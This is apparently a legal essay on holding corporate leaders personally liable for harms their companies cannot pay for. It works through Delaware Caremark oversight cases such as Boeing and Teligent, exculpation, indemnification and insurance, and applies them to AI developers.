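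Glynn's definition of an officer also covers whoever really runs the company, which addresses the problem of figureheads. It does not address the problem of a real chief executive who is sincerely overconfident, and Glynn's evidence that top officers like risk makes this problem look more serious. Personal liability would still make such a person somewhat more careful, but the effect could be smaller than for the typical manager.

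Directors might be harder to recruit than officers. Glynn predicts that if outside directors were automatically liable for the company's torts, most would leave, or would demand far more pay and excessive insurance and monitoring. They earn relatively little from the position and depend on officers for information. That is one reason Glynn's proposal leaves them out. Losing good outside directors could also make it harder to control the officers.

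These predictions about resignations rest on reasoning about incentives. Neither Glynn nor Hansmann and Kraakman give figures for how many able people have turned down a post because of liability. German experience suggests that companies can fill their boards under a severe rule, but only where insurance and weak enforcement make it much less severe in practice.

Glynn has some indirect evidence on whether personal liability makes managers too cautious. Senior managers already face such liability under American antitrust and environmental law, and Glynn finds no convincing sign that it has deterred much useful activity. After the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which included criminal penalties, the amount of oil spilled in American waters fell by 81 per cent while oil imports kept growing. But the Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, so it would be wrong to credit the whole fall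 to the threat of prosecution. Import volumes are also a poor guide to whether good candidates turned down jobs. The evidence counts against the more alarming predictions, but those laws do not make a chief executive liable for every tort the company commits.

Companies generally do not make managers pay damages for mere carelessness. Spamann (2015) argues in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?* that carefully tailored partial liability could in principle improve managers' incentives. A smaller penalty might also frighten away fewer candidates, but a penalty small enough to reassure a good candidate may be too small to outweigh the profit from risking a catastrophe.

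### When nobody will insure the harm

Kraakman took a middle position in a 1984 article. As Glynn summarises it, managerial liability is justifiable only if three conditions hold:

- managers can shift the risk to the company at little cost;
- adequate insurance is available;
- the legal rules are relatively clear.

A catastrophe fails the second condition if no insurer will cover it. It also largely fails the first, because shifting a risk to a company achieves little if the company cannot pay. Whether it meets the third depends on how the law defines the leader's duty.

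Kraakman thinks the main purpose of managerial liability is to protect victims when companies have too few assets. These conditions are consistent with that purpose if the company is short of money by choice. A taxi company that could buy proper insurance but carries only the legal minimum will probably buy more if its manager is personally liable. An operator that could cause $300 billion of harm cannot cover that harm by buying more insurance.

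A narrower rule would make leaders liable only if they failed to buy adequate insurance for the company. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that this rule would miss the largest harms. If the law excused companies that could not get insurance, it would not affect the firms that threaten other people most. If it required insurance anyway, some firms would have to close and others would buy so much that they might become less careful.

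Glynn accepts that some activities may be both uninsurable and worth having, but expects few of them. Small firms might leave such work to larger firms, which can spread the risk better. Something like this happened in American hazardous waste disposal. Hansmann and Kraakman report that many tiny firms with few assets dominated the industry in the 1970s. A 1976 law required minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law spread liability to parent companies, customers and lenders. The industry then consolidated into larger firms with much more capital. But a shift to larger firms offers little help when the harm could exceed the assets of even the largest.

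Glynn suggests that legislators could subsidise useful activities that would otherwise stop, or cap the damages. This does not require an insurer, but it relies on a legislature, rather than the threat of liability, to determine whether the activity is worth the risk. Vaccines show why one might want such an option. According to a Senate report that Glynn cites, two of the three American makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough decided in 1984 to stop making it because of liability costs. Those costs fell on the companies, and their officers faced no new threat. Glynn also cites the law professor Michael Green, who considers the evidence on drugs equivocal because nobody can systematically count the products that companies never developed.

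Hansmann and Kraakman would rather have shareholders pay the unpaid damages, each in proportion to their holding. If an accident left $260 billion unpaid, someone who had owned $4,000 of stock in a $40 billion company would owe $26,000. Shareholders together could pay far more than any management team, and the risk of having to pay would lower the share price of dangerous companies before any accident happened. Public companies have prospered under unlimited shareholder liability in the past, although Hansmann and Kraakman admit that the historical record does not establish whether it was efficient.

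Glynn thinks this reform has no political prospects, since American states have spent decades extending limited liability to more kinds of business. Pension and mutual funds might also cut their holdings to avoid liability, leaving nobody with a large enough stake to supervise management. Economically, shareholders look like the better source of money for a very large harm. But they are further from the decision than the chief executive, and most of them could not have judged whether that decision was safe.

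### Finding someone to blame

In a large organisation, the hardest thing to establish may be who was responsible. One engineer may skip a test because another team has promised to run it, while a manager shortens the schedule without knowing about either decision. Kraakman describes how expensive it can be for an outsider to work out which of a firm's many employees caused the harm, even when one of them clearly did. If the company is liable, the victim need not find out. The company can look for the culprit itself or, if that fails, improve its training and hiring.

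Making liability depend on one person's fault can also make the truth harder to find. Kraakman cites the economists Chu and Qian, who argue that a company has a strong incentive to hide evidence of an employee's negligence if it is liable only when that employee was negligent. A chief executive whose own savings were at risk would have even more reason to hide such evidence, or to avoid collecting it.

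Prosecuting managers alongside the company also risks creating scapegoats. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, notes that each defendant then has an incentive to implicate the others in return for a lighter sentence. This can bring out the truth, but it may also favour the defendant with the most to offer prosecutors. In one of Coffee's examples, the former general counsel of Gulf and Western received probation after agreeing to testify against the company. The company can also be the scapegoat. In another example, a company would have pleaded guilty under a tentative deal in exchange for prosecutors dropping the charges against individuals, but its founder rejected the deal.

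Glynn's rule makes the top officer liable because of the position, which largely avoids the search for a culprit. As a result, someone who did nothing wrong may have to pay. That may be acceptable for damages, since employers already pay for wrongs they did not commit, and an officer can bargain for protection before taking the job. Imprisoning someone who did nothing wrong is much harder to defend, but prison is the threat that works best against people who could never pay for the harm.

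Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects AI to make individual fault even harder to find. The people who build or use an AI system may not understand or foresee what it does, which makes it difficult to show that any of them was careless and harder to prove that directors and officers breached their duties. Petrin would therefore ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. American law already has a partial model for this, since some courts have combined the acts or knowledge of several employees and treated the result as the company's own, even though no single employee was at fault.

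Petrin thinks AI may eventually leave only a marginal role for managers' personal fault. AI systems could become so capable that it is questionable whether a human should make the final decision. Managers would then be stewards, responsible for ensuring that the company has suitable systems and controls, and much less for their own part in each decision. Petrin leaves open whether their personal liability would remain relevant at all.

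Petrin presents this as a long-term possibility and says that individual judgment is still central to managers' duties. Petrin also thinks cases in which nobody can be held responsible are probably rare, because harm from AI can usually be traced to company failures such as poor design, testing, deployment or supervision. People make many of the decisions behind those failures. A chief executive who cannot predict what a system will do may still know that the company has not finished testing it. Even in Petrin's imagined future, a leader who never set up proper controls could be personally at fault.

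The larger gap in the argument concerns the company's ability to pay. Petrin is mainly interested in who should be responsible for harm from AI, and holding the company to an objective standard may well be the best answer for harms it can pay for. But a duty that falls only on the company gives it too little reason to be careful about a harm that would cost many times its assets, even if fault were easier to prove.

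### Why fining only the company also fails

Coffee described a similar limit on criminal fines, which he called the deterrence trap. As the chance of being caught falls, the fine needed to deter a crime rises. If a crime brings in $1 million and the chance of being caught is 8 per cent, the fine has to be at least $12.5 million. A company worth $10 million cannot pay that, so no fine on the company will deter it.

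Large fines also hurt shareholders and others who had no part in the crime, which Coffee thought made judges reluctant to impose them. Individuals can be sent to prison, and Coffee thought the disgrace of a conviction mattered more to them than to a company.

Coffee argued against prosecuting only individuals. Prosecutors can often use the same evidence to convict both the company and its managers, sometimes in a single trial. Prosecuting both also seems right when the company cannot pay for the harm, since the company can change how its whole organisation works, and its leaders may still have something to lose after its assets have run out.

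But the chance of being caught also limits individual penalties. A safety violation may be easy to hide unless it leads to a disaster. Coffee contrasted such violations with price-fixing, which usually involves several companies and many potential witnesses. A safety violation can stay inside one firm, and those involved may persuade themselves that it was a reasonable judgment. Coffee thought the chance of detection could be below 10 per cent for some corporate crimes. At 10 per cent, the chief executive in the earlier release example would need to face a $1.4 billion penalty, nearly three times the $500 million they had outside the company.

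## Whether oversight duties under Caremark can reach a leader's fault

People injured by a large company can rarely show that its chief executive knew about a particular skipped safety check. They might not need to under the Caremark duty, which binds the directors and officers of companies formed in Delaware, as many large American companies are. These leaders can be liable if they never set up a way to find out about such failures, or if they found out and deliberately did nothing, but only if they acted in bad faith.

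### What counts as bad faith

The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company law disputes. Directors are liable under that ruling only for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". Chancellor Allen, who wrote the ruling, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

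In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court divided the duty into two branches. McCormick (2025) sets them out in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*. Shareholders can bring a no-system claim if the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to the board. They can bring a red-flags claim if the directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it or ignored clear warnings. Either way, the directors must have known they were not doing their job.

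The courts require bad faith because they treat oversight as part of a director's duty of loyalty. A director who tries to monitor the company and does it badly has been careless, not disloyal, and exculpation clauses in company charters commonly shield directors from damages for carelessness. Even gross negligence is not enough. Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that gross negligence in Delaware company law already means something close to recklessness, and that bad faith is worse. Caremark plaintiffs must therefore prove more than Petrin would require of outsiders who sue a leader directly. A chief executive might be liable for knowing that nobody was reporting on safety and choosing to leave it that way, but would not be liable merely because they should have known about the skipped check.

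Courts dismissed almost all Caremark claims at an early stage until the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The ice cream maker Blue Bell had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people and shut down its production. The trial judge dismissed a shareholder's suit because the company had a sanitation manual, an outside safety auditor and managers who regularly reported to the board. The Supreme Court reversed because no board committee was responsible for food safety and directors heard about it only when managers chose to tell them. Directors have wide discretion over how they monitor a company, but they must at least try to set up a reasonable board-level system that covers its central legal risks.

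In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have oversight duties too. These duties usually cover only the officer's own area, which for a chief executive is presumably the whole business. A finance chief, unlike a head of marketing, must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting on the company's finances. An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it to a more senior officer or the board. The extension matters because officers run the company and usually learn about dangers first.

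### Breaking the law and taking a risk

The duty to monitor "central legal risks" differs from any duty to monitor business risks. In 2009, after Citigroup lost heavily on subprime mortgages, Chancellor Chandler refused to hold its directors liable for failing to see the danger, calling the monitoring of business risk "fundamentally different" from monitoring compliance with the law. Directors have discretion to take business risks but not to break the law. Companies make money by taking such risks, and a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to decide whether a risk was reasonable.

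The Court of Chancery applied this distinction to cybersecurity in 2022, after hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and shareholders sued its board over weak security. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a business. But no statute or regulation set how much the company had to spend on stopping criminals, so the court treated that spending as a business decision and dismissed the suit. It noted that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, although it could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which one might. The state's supreme court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

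Will (2026) took the same approach in *Marchner v. Riley*, dismissing a shareholder's suit in March 2026. The financial firm B. Riley had put $216.5 million into the buyout of a company run by a friend of B. Riley's founder, and had about $200 million in loans tied to the friend. Months later, the friend was implicated in an alleged fraud at a third company, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. The court found that the supposed red flags, such as falling projections and a credit downgrade, were ordinary business risks, and that any lawbreaking had happened at a company the firm's directors had no duty to monitor. Bad faith requires actual knowledge, so it was not enough that the directors "should have" known more.

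In a 2011 case at the other extreme, shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy alleged that its chief executive had knowingly broken mine safety laws to cut costs and that the board had let it happen. The court thought this could be bad faith even if the lawbreaking was profitable, because leaders who knowingly make a Delaware company break the law are not being loyal to it.

This distinction matters even more when a company could not pay for the harm it might do. In the earlier example of an AI release, shareholders stood to gain even though the expected harm was far larger. If no law forbids such a release, directors who approve it are arguably serving the company's financial interests. A duty owed to the company then gives a court little reason to object, however bad the decision is for everyone else. But leaders who knowingly break a safety law by approving the release cannot use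 the expected profit as a defence.

A new safety statute can therefore widen the Caremark duty without mentioning directors. If it required developers to test for a particular danger before release, compliance would probably become a central legal risk, and the board would have to try to monitor it. A report that the company had skipped the test could then be a red flag. A vaguer statute would widen the duty less, because directors who had to ensure "reasonable" testing could disagree in good faith about what that meant.

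The courts have stated the rule inconsistently. Zurn quotes one decision in which a red flag had to show that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A lawful release with a 5 per cent chance of destroying the company might fit those words. But the same opinion also quotes a decision requiring "legal violations so obvious and material" that ignoring them amounts to bad faith. The outcomes so far fit this second, narrower version better.

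### Two suits against Boeing's board

Shareholders have sued Boeing's directors twice over aircraft safety. The results were very different, mainly because the board had changed how it monitored safety.

| | First suit | Second suit |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people | A door plug blew off a plane in January 2024; eight people had minor injuries |
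| How the board monitored safety beforehand | No safety committee or regular safety reports | A safety committee, and safety discussed at every board meeting |
| Main allegations | The board had no monitoring system and ignored the first crash | The board ignored dozens of warnings and set unsafe production targets |
| Outcome | Survived a motion to dismiss; settled in 2021 for $237.5 million | Dismissed on August 13, 2026 |

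The first suit concerned directors who had discussed the 2018 crash but decided against an internal investigation. The second plane crashed about five months later. The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed both the no-system claim and the red-flags claim to go ahead. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* quotes her statement that the board had "publicly lied" about how it monitored the plane's safety. But the case never reached trial, so no court finally found that any director had acted in bad faith. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that the judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

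The settlement was one of the largest ever in a derivative suit, and the directors' insurers paid it. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts Boeing's costs from the crashes at about $22.5 billion by 2020, so the company recovered roughly 1 per cent of that. Boeing also agreed to create an independent safety committee, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

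Those reforms did a lot to protect the directors in the second suit. A supplier had delivered a fuselage with faulty rivets to Boeing's factory. Workers removed four bolts from a door plug, which fills an unused exit, to reach the rivets. They never put the bolts back, recorded their removal or had the work inspected. The plug came off at 15,000 feet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then audited Boeing and the supplier and alleged 97 failures to comply with its rules.

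The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from reports to the board. Zurn held that a warning counts as a red flag only if it reached the directors, made the need to act obvious, and pointed to misconduct similar to what caused the later harm. Reports about inexperienced workers and defective parts described business risks. The shareholders did not show that reports about debris left in aircraft and poor control of tools were connected to the missing bolts. The production targets did not break any law, and Boeing had delayed increases in production when problems arose.

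Two of the warnings were harder to dismiss. The board received reports in 2022 and 2023 that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. According to the 2023 report, the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn gave more weight to the efforts, which included new training and several investigations of the cause, and concluded that management was working on the problem. On this reasoning, a board can know for years that its company is failing to follow the rules and still avoid liability, as long as managers keep trying to fix the problem.

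The other warning was more directly related to the accident, because workers had removed the bolts without recording it. According to Boeing's later plea agreement, the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over the company's policy on such removals. The board's reports mentioned FAA investigations and compliance actions, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what these particular actions concerned. Vague reports thus helped protect the board. This gives directors a bad incentive, although a board that receives only vague reports might face a no-system claim instead.

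Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record each risk, what caused the problem, who is responsible for it and what they are doing about it. Such records protect directors whose efforts failed, but should not protect those who knew about a violation and decided to let it continue. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank, the court allowed a claim to go ahead where the directors had responded to warnings of illegal practices but took a year and a half to end them while they looked for ways to replace the lost revenue.

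Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the second Boeing ruling as taking a narrower view of the duty than the Regions case did. They also note that the facts differed, since Boeing's board had spent years trying to improve safety and showed no sign of choosing to delay compliance. The shareholders had hoped that a company with Boeing's history would face a stricter test, which Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes as a "repeat offender" theory, but Zurn applied the usual standard.

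In the second suit, the court never decided whether Boeing's officers had done anything wrong. Before bringing a derivative suit, shareholders must ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of its members could not consider the request impartially. Zurn found that most of the directors were unlikely to be liable themselves, so the board could decide whether to sue the officers, and the shareholders' claims against them failed too. A chief executive is therefore hard to hold liable through a derivative suit if the board met its own duties.

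Shareholders also have to get past this obstacle with little evidence. They can inspect certain company records before suing, but generally cannot demand emails or question witnesses. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* reports that in June 2025 Zurn refused to let the Boeing shareholders use documents the parties had already exchanged in a related federal case.

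### Suing on behalf of a bankrupt company

These obstacles largely disappear when a company goes bankrupt. Control of its legal claims can then pass from the board to someone who acts for its creditors, such as a bankruptcy trustee. That person has no reason to protect the old leaders and can read the company's emails.

*Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* shows the difference. Teligent was a generic drug maker in New Jersey that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make its products. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA repeatedly told Teligent about violations, which got worse. A shareholder, Gary Buchanan, brought a derivative suit in May 2021, and Teligent filed for bankruptcy that October. In 2023 the court replaced Buchanan as plaintiff with the company itself, under the control of Alfred Giuliano. The bankruptcy court had appointed Giuliano to oversee the process as a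 plan administrator, not a trustee.

Because the company was now suing its own former leaders, Giuliano did not have to show that the board was biased. He also only had to describe circumstances in which it was reasonably conceivable that the company would win, whereas shareholders in a derivative suit must give specific facts showing that enough of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

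Access to emails helped most with the claims against officers. After an inspection in 2016, the chief executive suggested mentioning it in the slides for the next board meeting. The chief scientific officer advised against this, and the slides did not mention it. In 2019 the chief executive discussed hiding part of a factory behind drywall before the FDA returned. The factory's manager replied that they didn't have "enough lipstick for that pig".

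In September 2025, McCormick allowed the claim that the directors had set up no oversight system to go ahead, describing the facts as "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". No committee monitored compliance with FDA rules, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mentioned them. Managers decided what to tell the board.

But the red-flags claim against the directors failed because of the same facts. A board that relied on its managers' account might not have understood how serious the warnings were. A red-flags claim could proceed against the chief executive and chief scientific officer because they apparently knew about the problems and failed to report them. McCormick dismissed the finance chief from the case because FDA compliance was outside that officer's area. A claim of grossly negligent oversight against the two remaining officers also failed, because gross negligence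 was not enough to make them liable.

The former leaders later asked permission to seek judgment without a trial. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) allowed this in August only on whether some claims came too late, and doubted that the other issues could be settled without a trial. The case may therefore produce a rare judgment after trial on whether leaders' failure to monitor was in bad faith. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows Chapter 11 administrator's Caremark claims* notes that suits of this kind after a bankruptcy are becoming more frequent.

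Bankruptcy makes the Caremark duty easier to enforce just when the company can no longer pay for the harm, and leaders who know this have more reason to set up proper monitoring beforehand. But bankruptcy only changes who can sue and what they have to show at the start, and they still have to prove bad faith to win.

### Who gets the money, and how much

Injured people benefit from a Caremark suit only as creditors of the company. They usually rank behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets, and share what is left with everyone else the company owes.

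The injured people's share depends on how large the harm was. Suppose a bankrupt company owes $9 billion to unsecured lenders and suppliers, and $1 billion to people it injured. Leaving aside legal costs, the injured people would get 10 cents of each dollar that its leaders paid to these creditors. If the harm was $300 billion instead, they would get about 97 cents. So in a catastrophe, victims would lose little by having the money pass through the company first.

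How much the leaders owe is less clear. Suppose a company with $40 billion does $300 billion of harm because its leaders failed to monitor it. None of these rulings decides whether the company has lost $300 billion or only the $40 billion it had. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) reports that the court in the first Boeing suit found that directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability for "Boeing's losses". But Boeing could still pay its bills after the crashes, so the question did not arise.

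The argument for the larger figure is that the company is a legal person and owes the whole $300 billion. The original *Caremark* opinion was also concerned with directors who expose a company to "enormous legal liability", whether or not it can pay. The leaders could answer that a debt the company will never pay costs it nothing, and might add that the larger figure would let injured people collect, through the company, on a duty its leaders never owed them. The argument for the larger figure seems stronger, because whoever sues on behalf of a bankrupt company acts mainly for the people it owes, though a court could reasonably disagree.

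The answer hardly matters for a chief executive worth $2 billion, since either amount would take everything, but it matters a lot if the company had few assets. Suppose a company with $1 million does $500 million of harm, and its chief executive has $50 million. The chief executive could lose the whole $50 million under the larger measure, but would owe at most $1 million under the smaller one. Leaders could then reduce their own liability by keeping the company poor, which is the problem that personal liability is meant to solve.

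### What this means for AI developers

Coleman, King and Janvier reported in *Operational AI Washing* (June 2026) that Delaware's courts had not yet finally decided how the Caremark duty applies to AI. They expect the courts to use the existing rules. For a company whose main business is building AI models, model safety laws would probably be a central legal risk, as food safety was for Blue Bell. A board that received no regular reports on compliance with those laws would be taking a serious legal risk.

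A developer could easily avoid that mistake. Coleman and colleagues compare two sets of board minutes. In the first, the board hears an update on AI from the chief technology officer and takes no action. In the second, directors ask about a backlog in testing a model and request written answers within 30 days. Coleman and colleagues think the first would give directors no protection and the second would satisfy both branches of the duty. But a board could ask good questions, record the answers and still approve a release that endangers the public.

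In a tort suit, having studied a danger may count against directors who then go ahead with the activity, as in the British Columbia Law Institute's example of the mining dam. Under Caremark, however, the same study is evidence that the directors were doing their job, and it would probably protect them if the activity was lawful.

Many of the worst harms from AI might also come from other people's crimes, such as a terrorist using a model to design a weapon. In the SolarWinds case, the court let the board decide how much effort to put into stopping criminals where no law required a particular effort. A developer's own safety policy would not obviously change this, because a voluntary promise is not a law. That could change if a statute required the company to follow its policy, or if its leaders lied about following it.

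The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* is more optimistic about suits where no binding law applies. It suggests that some AI risks might be extreme enough to fit the exception the SolarWinds court imagined. It also reads that case as leaving room for liability when a company depends heavily on something, the risk is widespread, and non-binding industry standards call for action. This is possible, and a danger to millions of people would clearly be extreme. But the SolarWinds court was describing bad faith, which requires more than a very large risk. The argument would be strongest against directors who knew about a catastrophic danger and did nothing to monitor it, and weak against those who monitored it closely and decided to accept it.

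Some leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, are public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company. A board can therefore more easily turn down a profitable but dangerous release, and would find it harder to defend approving one on profit alone.

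However, this does little to make directors liable. The statute gives the people affected no right to sue over how directors balance the interests involved. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest are still protected from damages even if they balance those interests badly. The statute also does not change the requirement of bad faith in oversight cases.

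A ruling on a lawful but catastrophic risk would do the most to settle how far the duty reaches. If a court allowed a claim against directors who had ignored such a risk, developers would have to monitor it even if legislators had not acted. If the court rejected the claim even on extreme facts, the duty would reach only as far as safety laws do. The Delaware Supreme Court could also decide how long a board may tolerate known violations while managers try to fix them, since the Regions and second Boeing rulings give boards quite different guidance. If the Teligent case ends in a judgment for the company, the court will have to calculate how much the bankrupt company lost because its leaders did not monitor it.

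## Who pays in the end under exculpation, indemnification and insurance

A leader who is legally liable may still pay nothing, because the company's charter may cancel the claim, or the company or an insurer may pay it. Delaware allows all three within limits, but some of the protection disappears when the company runs out of money.

### Clauses that cancel a claim

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for a breach of duty. These exculpation clauses mainly cover carelessness. They cannot protect a director who was disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law, took an improper personal benefit or approved an unlawful dividend.

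Delaware introduced exculpation clauses in 1986. A year earlier, its Supreme Court had ruled against the directors of Trans Union for approving the company's sale without informing themselves properly. Insurance for directors had also become scarce and expensive. The bill's synopsis, reproduced in The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986), describes the reform as a response to changes in the insurance market.

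Officers gained protection much later than directors, and their protection is narrower. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis* explains that since August 1, 2022, a charter can protect certain officers, but not when the company sues them or someone sues on its behalf. A chief executive can therefore still owe damages for a grossly careless decision if shareholders bring a derivative suit or, after a bankruptcy, a trustee sues in the company's name. Under the Teligent ruling, officers are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, so this gap in protection mainly concerns bad decisions.

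An exculpation clause limits only what leaders owe to the company and its shareholders, so an outsider whom the company injures can sue its leaders as if the clause did not exist.

### What the company may pay for its leaders

Section 145 of the Delaware Code lets a company indemnify a leader who is sued by an outsider, which means paying the leader's legal costs and any settlement or judgment. The leader must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. The company may also pay a criminal fine if the leader had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful as well. A conviction does not automatically rule this out. If the person is a current leader, directors who are not parties to the case can decide whether these conditions were met.

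A chief executive who honestly but carelessly approved a flawed safety plan could have the company pay all the damages. One who approved the plan knowing it broke the law would probably fail the good-faith test for indemnification.

The rules are stricter for derivative suits. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company cannot indemnify leaders for judgments in these suits. Otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. It can pay a leader's legal costs, but if the court finds the leader liable to the company, the court must approve the payment.

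The company can also pay legal costs as they arise. A current director or officer only has to promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. This helps even leaders who acted in bad faith, because nobody has yet decided whether they did. A leader who wins is entitled to have the company pay the costs, even if the claim failed on a technicality.

### What insurance adds

Under section 145(g), a company can buy insurance for its leaders against liabilities that it could not legally pay itself. This insurance matters a great deal in Caremark cases. Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, points out that exculpation clauses do not protect leaders from these claims. The company also could not indemnify a leader who had acted in bad faith for the judgment, so only insurance could cover it.

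In the 2021 Boeing settlement, which followed this pattern, the directors paid nothing. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) quotes the agreement, which obliged only the insurers to pay. According to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021), the money went to the company, after a deduction for the shareholders' lawyers.

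Meta's directors had similar protection. Shareholders alleged that the board had overpaid in a $5 billion privacy settlement with a regulator to shield chief executive Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. They sought at least $7 billion but settled for $190 million, about 3 per cent of that, after one day of trial. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the directors' insurance would pay the whole $190 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that the court approved the shareholder settlement that April.

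A typical policy has three parts:

- Side A pays leaders directly when the company cannot or may not indemnify them.
- Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them.
- Side C covers claims against the company itself, which at a listed company usually means claims by investors.

Sides A, B and C of the policy usually share one limit, so money spent on the company is no longer available to its leaders. Side C can also raise the price of settlements. PropertyCasualty360's *Litigation Trends* (2018) argues that when both the company and its leaders are fully insured, they will often settle at any price within the policy limit because they have no reason to bargain hard.

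Legal costs normally count towards the policy limit too. PropertyCasualty360's *Escalating D&O Defense Costs Fuel Disputes Between Carriers, Insureds* (2010) reports that these costs often reach tens of millions of dollars in long cases and passed $100 million in cases such as that of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Companies can buy a separate Side A policy that only their leaders can use.

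### What the policies leave out

Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but only after a final court ruling establishes them. Leaders who settle avoid that ruling, so they can keep their cover even when the evidence against them is strong. Delaware similarly requires policies from captives, which are insurers that a company owns, to exclude deliberate crimes, deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law, but only after a final ruling in the case against the leader.

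A captive insurer could be useful to a company that no ordinary insurer will cover. If the company goes bankrupt, its promise to indemnify a leader is worth little, but money it has already placed in the captive may still be there, as long as other creditors cannot reach it.

Most directors' and officers' policies also exclude claims for bodily injury, property damage and pollution, which companies generally insure separately. If a worker died because of a skipped safety check and the family sued the chief executive, such a policy would probably not pay. The company's general liability policy might, since general liability policies commonly cover leaders for their work, but it has its own limits and exclusions.

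A shareholders' suit over the same death could still be covered. Boeing's insurers paid in a suit that followed fatal crashes, because the shareholders were suing over the company's losses. Coverage can depend on the wording of the exclusion. Excluding claims "for" bodily injury would leave such a suit covered, but excluding any claim "arising out of" bodily injury might not.

Another common exclusion removes coverage for claims by one insured party against another. It stops a company from suing its own leaders just to collect the insurance money. After a bankruptcy, however, an insurer may argue that the exclusion also applies to a trustee who sues in the company's name. Many policies make an exception for trustees and derivative suits, but leaders whose policy lacks one can lose their coverage when the company can no longer help them.

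### The same judgment before and after bankruptcy

Suppose a chief executive, acting in good faith, makes a careless decision that costs other businesses money. A court orders the executive to pay them $150 million. The executive has $20 million in savings. The company's insurance policy had a limit of $100 million, but legal costs have used up $20 million of it. Ignoring any deductible, the judgment is paid as follows.

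| | Solvent company | Insolvent company |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | $80m | $80m |
| Company pays | $70m | $0 |
| Chief executive pays | $0 | $20m |
| Victims never receive | $0 | $50m |

If the company is solvent, it pays the victims in full and gets $80 million back from the insurer under Side B. If it is insolvent, its promise to indemnify the executive is worthless. The insurer pays $80 million under Side A, and the executive owes the remaining $70 million but has only $20 million. So the executive is most exposed when the company has failed, even though the decision, the judgment and the policy are the same in both cases.

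The executive might still avoid paying personally by settling. Many victims would accept the $80 million of insurance money and leave the executive's savings alone, because they would give up at most $20 million and further legal fees would reduce what is left of the policy. Before a judgment, they would also have to weigh the risk of losing.

That bargain is much less attractive to victims after a catastrophe. If the harm was $300 billion and the chief executive had $2 billion, victims who settled for the $80 million would give up 25 times as much. Insurance protects a leader's wealth only if the claim fits within the policy or the victims agree to take no more than the policy pays. Insurance should therefore weaken deterrence more for harms of tens of millions of dollars than for a catastrophe, provided the victims can prove their case against the leader.

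### How often leaders have paid

Outside directors have very rarely paid anything themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages, settlements or legal costs with their own money. They searched court decisions, news reports and regulators' announcements, and interviewed lawyers at 91 firms and executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. They found 13 cases, while investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004.

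Ten of the 13 cases concerned failures of oversight, and in nine of those the company was insolvent. The directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, paid $24.75 million between them. Enron's directors paid $14.5 million in two settlements. In both cases, the lead plaintiffs insisted on personal payments.

The one solvent company was Trans Union, whose directors were also the only ones in the study to pay after a trial. Their case settled for $23.5 million, but their insurance covered only $10 million. The family that had bought the company paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Investors can also pay on a director's behalf. When a jury awarded a large sum against an outside director of the disk-drive maker MiniScribe, the investment bank that the director had founded paid it.

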